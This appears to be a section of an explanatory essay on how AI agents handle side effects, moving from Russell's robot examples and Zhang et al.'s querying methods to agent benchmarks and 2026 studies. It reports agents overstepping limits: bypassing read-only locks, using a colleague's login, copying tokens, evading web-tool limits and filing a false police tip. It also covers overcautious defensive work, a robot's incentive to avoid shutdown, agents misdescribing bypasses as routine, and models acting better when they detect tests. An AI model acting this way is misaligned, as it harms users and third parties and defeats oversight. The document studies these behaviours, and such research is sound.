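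These results apply to a person who knows what matters but can't put it all into one goal. At every check, the person must be able to judge the sensitivity of every attribute, including those the proxy omits. Someone who doesn't notice the air getting thinner won't add oxygen to the proxy in time. The person must also remain able to change the goal, and a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this. Similarly, in Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it then couldn't fetch the coffee.

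### Leaving outcomes incomparable

An agent could record which outcomes the stated preferences leave unranked instead of treating them as equally good. But it would still need a rule for choosing among them. If it may take any option to which no other is preferred, the robot fetching coffee may still break the vase. If it may act only when the preferences rank the result above doing nothing, the robot will stay where it is, as in the earlier coffee examples.

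The second rule does allow some progress when resources are unused. If only seven of the nine units are in use, at (1, 1, 5), the robot can raise the first two attributes to 2 without touching the third. Raising either of them further would take units from the third, and the stated preferences would not rank the result above (2, 2, 5), so the robot would need more information.

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The agent asks the user for permission before changing any feature in the third group.

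In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. There are three boxes, three doors and a carpet, and the robot doesn't know whether the user minds if it moves the boxes, opens or closes the doors, or dirties the carpet. Suppose there is also a long detour that changes none of these, and that the shorter routes save the following numbers of steps:

| Route | What it changes | Steps saved |
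|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet | 8 |
| Past box 1 | box 1, door 2 | 6 |
| Past box 2 | box 2, door 2 | 5 |
| Around the boxes | door 2 | 4 |

The robot first works out which questions could affect its plan. Its best route with no restrictions crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. It then plans again as if the carpet were off limits, finds that the next route involves box 1 and door 2, and continues in this way. The third box and the other doors never become relevant, because changing them would not help, whatever the user said about the other features.

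Zhang and colleagues then limit the robot to one question about a small number of features. It chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by not asking a different question of the same size. If it can ask about two features, it should ask about the carpet and door 2. In the worst case, the user would have allowed changes to box 1 and door 2 but not the carpet, and the robot would save 4 steps when it could have saved 6, a regret of 2. If it asked about box 1 and door 2 instead, it might miss permission to cross the carpet, a regret of 8.

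If no plan avoids all the unknown features, the robot must ask before it starts. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) gives a method for this case that finds a safe plan, or proves that none exists, while asking about as few features as possible.

### Uncertainty about what the rest is worth

An agent can also treat an unmentioned attribute as having an unknown value. Russell expects such an agent to be "minimally invasive", avoiding changes to things whose value it doesn't know. But Russell also notes that an agent may as well replace the unknown values with their average if it can't learn more about a person's preferences. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to value a vase at 10 or, if the owner wants to be rid of it, at −10. The average is 0, so a robot that can't ask will break the vase to save four steps,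 just as a robot indifferent to the vase would.

If each step is worth 1, the robot gains 4 on average by breaking the vase without asking. If it asks first, it takes the long way and gains nothing when the owner wants the vase, and gains 14 when the owner doesn't. The average is 7, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the gain by less than 3.

In a similar example from *Human Compatible*, Robbie considers booking a hotel for Harriet. Robbie thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Explaining the plan and letting her stop it is worth 18 on average, because there is a 60% chance she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average.

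Asking helps only with attributes the robot can represent. In another of Russell's examples, Robbie learns how much Harriet cares about each item on a long list of environmental concerns, including sea level, temperature and rainfall. The colour of the sky is not on the list, so Robbie will turn the sky orange without hesitation if doing so slightly improves the listed items. Russell suggests that a robot should allow for an unlimited number of unknown attributes and look for a new one whenever it can't explain a person's choices. In 2019 Russell knew of no working robot of this kind.

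## How language-model agents are told and tested to leave the rest alone

The robots in Russell's examples could protect only what someone had put on their list of attributes. Language models have learned from text what people usually care about, so developers now tell them in ordinary English to leave everything else as it is, and rely on the model to work out what "everything else" includes. This matters most for agents, which are language models that can also take actions such as editing files, running commands or filling in web forms.

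### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version lists "controlling side effects" and "staying within bounds" among the ways to limit the damage when a model makes a mistake (OpenAI, 2025). Under the spec, an agent and its user should share an understanding of which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop and ask. Agents should take particular care over changes that are hard to undo, and prefer reversible approaches, such as backing up a file before editing it. But they should also avoid constantly asking people for confirmation.

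OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a model that has to "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". These demands are in tension. If a user asks an agent to book a hotel without mentioning the room, the cancellation terms or the card to charge, the agent has to settle all three to make the booking. It therefore can't leave everything unmentioned alone, and has to distinguish details the user left for it to decide from things the user wanted it not to change.

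Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to respect standards that people don't think to mention. For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants to hear about any others it notices, but not necessarily to have them fixed.

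The advice about bugs is a practical way to handle the two readings of "all else being equal". Claude may have good reason to think the user would prefer the program without the second bug. If Claude mentions the bug but leaves the code as it was, the user can act on that preference.

The constitution also compares Claude to a conscientious professional who stays within what they have been asked and authorised to do. If Claude can't complete a task within its limits, it should report this instead of getting round a safeguard.

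OpenAI's approach leaves the model to judge the scope when nobody has discussed it, and how serious a side effect must be to justify an interruption. Anthropic's approach leaves the model to judge which unstated standards a person holds and what they would approve if asked. Neither company supplies a list of things to preserve, a baseline, or a weight like the λ in side-effect penalties. A written instruction also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, but warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

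### Tests as definitions of "the rest"

To test whether an agent leaves the rest alone, researchers must decide what counts as the rest, at least for the test. Three well-known benchmarks do this in different ways.

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. For each problem, the evaluation works like this:

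1. The agent receives the report and the project's code as it was before the developers fixed the problem.
2. The agent edits the code.
3. The evaluator adds the tests that accompanied the developers' own fix and runs them.
4. The agent succeeds if it passes two groups of tests: those that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and those that passed both before and after.

The first group of tests checks whether the agent achieved the goal, and the second checks whether it left the rest alone. Like van Benthem and colleagues' list Γ, the second group specifies what has to stay the same. An agent that corrects how a program displays dates but breaks how it sorts them fails if a test in the second group covers sorting.

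Damage to anything the tests don't cover goes unnoticed. The evaluator runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so an agent can break a distant part of the project and still pass. It can also leave stray files or delete a useful comment. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of how coding agents repair violations of a project's rules, lists other requirements that tests often miss, such as limits on which parts of a program may depend on which others, or a ban on printing to the console.

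The second benchmark, tau-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues released in 2024, puts the agent in the role of a customer service worker for a shop or an airline. Another language model plays the customer. Suppose the customer wants to exchange a keyboard:

1. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools that read and change the company's database, following a written company policy.
2. The evaluator takes a fresh copy of the original database and carries out the correct actions, which the benchmark's authors have written down in advance.
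3. The evaluator compares the two final databases. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent gave the customer certain information.

The agent fails if the final database differs in any way from the correct one, so exchanging the keyboard and also cancelling the customer's order for a lamp counts as failure, even though no one wrote a test for the lamp order. Here "the rest" means everything in the database that the correct changes don't touch. This strict test requires each task to have only one correct final state, so the script must specify the customer's wishes in enough detail to rule out any others.

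An agent can still misbehave in ways that the final database doesn't show. It could look up another customer's address, process the exchange without the confirmation that company policy requires, or cancel the lamp and then restore the order exactly.

AppWorld, by Harsh Trivedi and colleagues (2024), simulates nine everyday apps for things like shopping, payments and email. It allows for tasks with several good solutions:

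1. The evaluator saves the contents of all the apps before the agent starts.
2. The agent completes the task by writing code that operates the apps.
3. The evaluator works out which records the agent added, changed or deleted.
4. Tests written for that task check that the required changes are there and that there are no others, which AppWorld calls collateral damage.

If an AppWorld task is to repay a friend for dinner, the tests can require one new payment of the right amount and accept any wording in the note. Paying the friend twice, or deleting an old payment, would be collateral damage. But the author of each task decides which differences are acceptable, and tests that accept any note also accept an insulting one. Like tau-bench, AppWorld doesn't detect when an agent reads private messages it had no reason to open.

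Because both benchmarks compare only the starting and final states, they enforce something like Weld and Etzioni's restore rules but not their dont-disturb rules. An agent that left the front door open all afternoon but shut it before the final check would pass. The benchmarks also avoid the problem of choosing a baseline, since almost nothing in their simulated worlds changes unless the agent changes it.

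### Counting more kinds of change

Newer tests examine what agents do during a task as well as the changes that remain afterward. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents about 7,400 routine tasks, such as completing a function, moving it to another file, deleting a file or running a piece of code. It used eleven measures of what went wrong, some of which compare files before and after the task. For others, a language model reads the log of the agent's actions and judges whether the agent read files it didn't need, or unnecessarily installed software or changed settings.

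The tests covered models from 2025, so the results don't show what current models do. But they do show how much a ranking depends on which changes count. These are the percentages of code-writing tasks in which the agent made three kinds of unrequested change:

| Agent software and model | Function's written description | Unrelated files | Computing environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 50.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
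| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 59.3 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Agno, GPT-5 | 31.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 9.8 |

Claude Code was by far the most careful of the four with the descriptions programmers write to explain a function, but the least careful with the environment. Someone who cares about the text of the code would rank these systems differently from someone who shares a server with the agent. The first three rows use the same model, so the large differences between them come from the software that connects the model to its tools.

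Do and colleagues concluded that these agents misuse their tools, and that better prompts alone won't solve the problem. Their remedy combines written guidelines with tools designed to make misuse harder. It reduced misbehaviour by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands, and the agents completed more tasks. These figures are averages over eleven measures, including syntax errors and failure to do the task, so they don't measure side effects alone.

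Agents also do too much because they are cautious. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) studies unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, such as testing far more than the task calls for. Developers who judged the results would accept 38% of runs with such work without changes, compared with 78% of runs without it. Instructions that stated how much protection was wanted, for instance by giving a number of repetitions, gave agents a point at which to stop.

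*Fixed or Deleted?* found that agents working alone usually edited the code when asked to review a change that contained no defect. The word "review" may have led them to expect one. A benchmark of only real bugs can't reveal this habit, because every task in it requires an edit.

### Continuing real conversations

A further difficulty is that capable models often recognise a test, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to avoid this by starting from real work. They took 100 recorded sessions in which people had used Claude Code on public projects, and continued each one as follows:

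1. A language model chooses a natural point at which to cut the session.
2. The model under test takes over as the coding agent, with the earlier conversation as its history.
3. Another model, the auditor, plays the user. It also writes the output of every command, and steers the conversation towards a prepared situation over at most three exchanges.
4. A judge model reads the result and decides whether the agent took a particular unrequested action after the cut.

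A judge comparing these conversations with other real ones picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time, versus 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios that an auditor invented from scratch. A model questioned in writing whether its situation was artificial in only five of the 900 runs, though a model could suspect this without writing it down.

Lim and Neo tested three models from 2026, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in three situations:

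| Situation | Unrequested action | Runs with the action, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | Editing, creating or deleting files | GPT-5.6 Terra 6, DeepSeek V4 Pro 15, Kimi K3 31 |
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's is nearby | Using the colleague's login | 1 to 6, highest for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| A file needed for the task is read-only | Getting round the protection | 87 to 94, highest for GPT-5.6 Terra |

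In one run of the first kind, a user asked how feasible something was, and DeepSeek V4 Pro replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." In another, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had made a design choice and whether that choice would cause a duplicate task. Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and edited three files. The user might well have wanted those edits, and on the comparative reading they could even be an improvement. But the user had asked for an explanation and might have preferred a different solution after hearing it.

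The judge's results for this situation also depend on whether comments and documentation belong to "the rest". A person checked ten of its verdicts and disagreed with three. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation, which the person thought too minor to count. Under the judge's instructions, every edit to a file counted, so Lim and Neo kept its verdicts and attributed the disagreement to the person's misunderstanding of the rule. By the person's standard, only about 55% of the runs that the judge flagged would count, which would nearly halve the rates in the first row, though that estimate rests on ten cases.

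The figures for read-only files are the most striking, but they are also the hardest to interpret, because the user had asked for a feature that required editing the file, and file permissions are sometimes wrong. An agent that removed the protection might have been correcting a mistake or overriding somebody's decision. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra tried to make the file writable, found that a second lock had blocked the attempt, and removed that lock too. It described both steps as routine repairs and continued without asking the user.

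Lim and Neo therefore repeated these 100 runs with an explicit rule in the project's instructions that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the protection in any run. Kimi K3 still did so in 13 runs. In one of them, it called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" and then reasoned that it needed to work around it.

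The low rates for the colleague's login probably understate the problem, because in some runs the agent never ran a command that would have shown it the login, so it could not use it. The comparison between models also needs some caution, because the auditor and the judge were both versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a relative of one of the models under test. The auditor made up the results of every command, so the study shows which actions the models chose, but not what those actions would have done to a real project.

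### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and servers in ways that nobody intended. The cases fall into four groups: exploiting a software flaw on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-access tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

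Anthropic called the real-world impact of the cases minimal and considered them much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Most of the cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given, according to a passage quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

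Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which a list of prohibitions failed. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions forbade it to log in anywhere, open accounts, give personal details, buy things or send anything that could do damage, but they didn't mention forms in general. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the police tip form, writing that it might have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

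Each item on that list protects something a designer could foresee an agent disturbing. The list didn't mention murder investigators' time, just as the earlier lists didn't mention the vase. A person given the same instructions would almost certainly have left the form alone, because they would have understood why the other items were there.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that most of the cases were found in a review of past transcripts that began in July 2026. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models. Rijo points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so it shows that such incidents happen but not how often.

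### Can models infer the rest from context?

Much of this evidence suggests that models now understand quite well what to leave alone. On Lim and Neo's general scale of overeagerness, from 1 to 10, about seven in ten runs scored a 1 and no model averaged more than 1.53, although the situations were designed to tempt them. In the code-writing tasks, even the 2025 models seldom touched unrelated files. Nobody gave these agents a list of things to preserve. Without one, a planner of the kind that Klassen and colleagues built would have counted every change equally.

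But averages across tasks don't show where the failures occur. The read-only files led to far more unrequested actions than the questions did, and Anthropic's cases mostly began when Claude could not finish a task as given. Lim and Neo collect similar examples from developers' own reports. GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had asked only to keep the job running. Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on a programming tool by referring to the tool by another name. In each case, respecting the limit would have meant failing or asking for help.

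Some of these failures happened even though the model had the relevant information. Kimi K3 had just read the rule that put the file off limits. Anthropic's September assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents describes a comparable case, in which researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still went ahead. Like the robot that correctly predicts that the vase will break and takes the short way anyway, these models gave what they knew too little weight against finishing the task. Knowing more about what people care about would not have helped.

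How often this happens under pressure is uncertain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. But the testers had asked it to break into a simulated network, with internet access on and some of its usual safeguards off. Anthropic wrote of the September incidents that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack. That is plausible for attacks but less reassuring about smaller transgressions, because programmers often run into locked files and failed logins.

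The two views therefore apply to different situations. An agent that can reach its goal without crossing a limit will usually leave most other things alone. Good behaviour in those cases is weak evidence of what it will do when a limit blocks the way. Explicit rules help considerably, as the results for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro show, but someone must think of each rule in advance, and nobody anticipated the tip form. Cutting off internet access protects every website without anyone listing them. It also prevents legitimate tasks that need the internet, so it suits a company's internal tests better than an agent whose job is to book a hotel.
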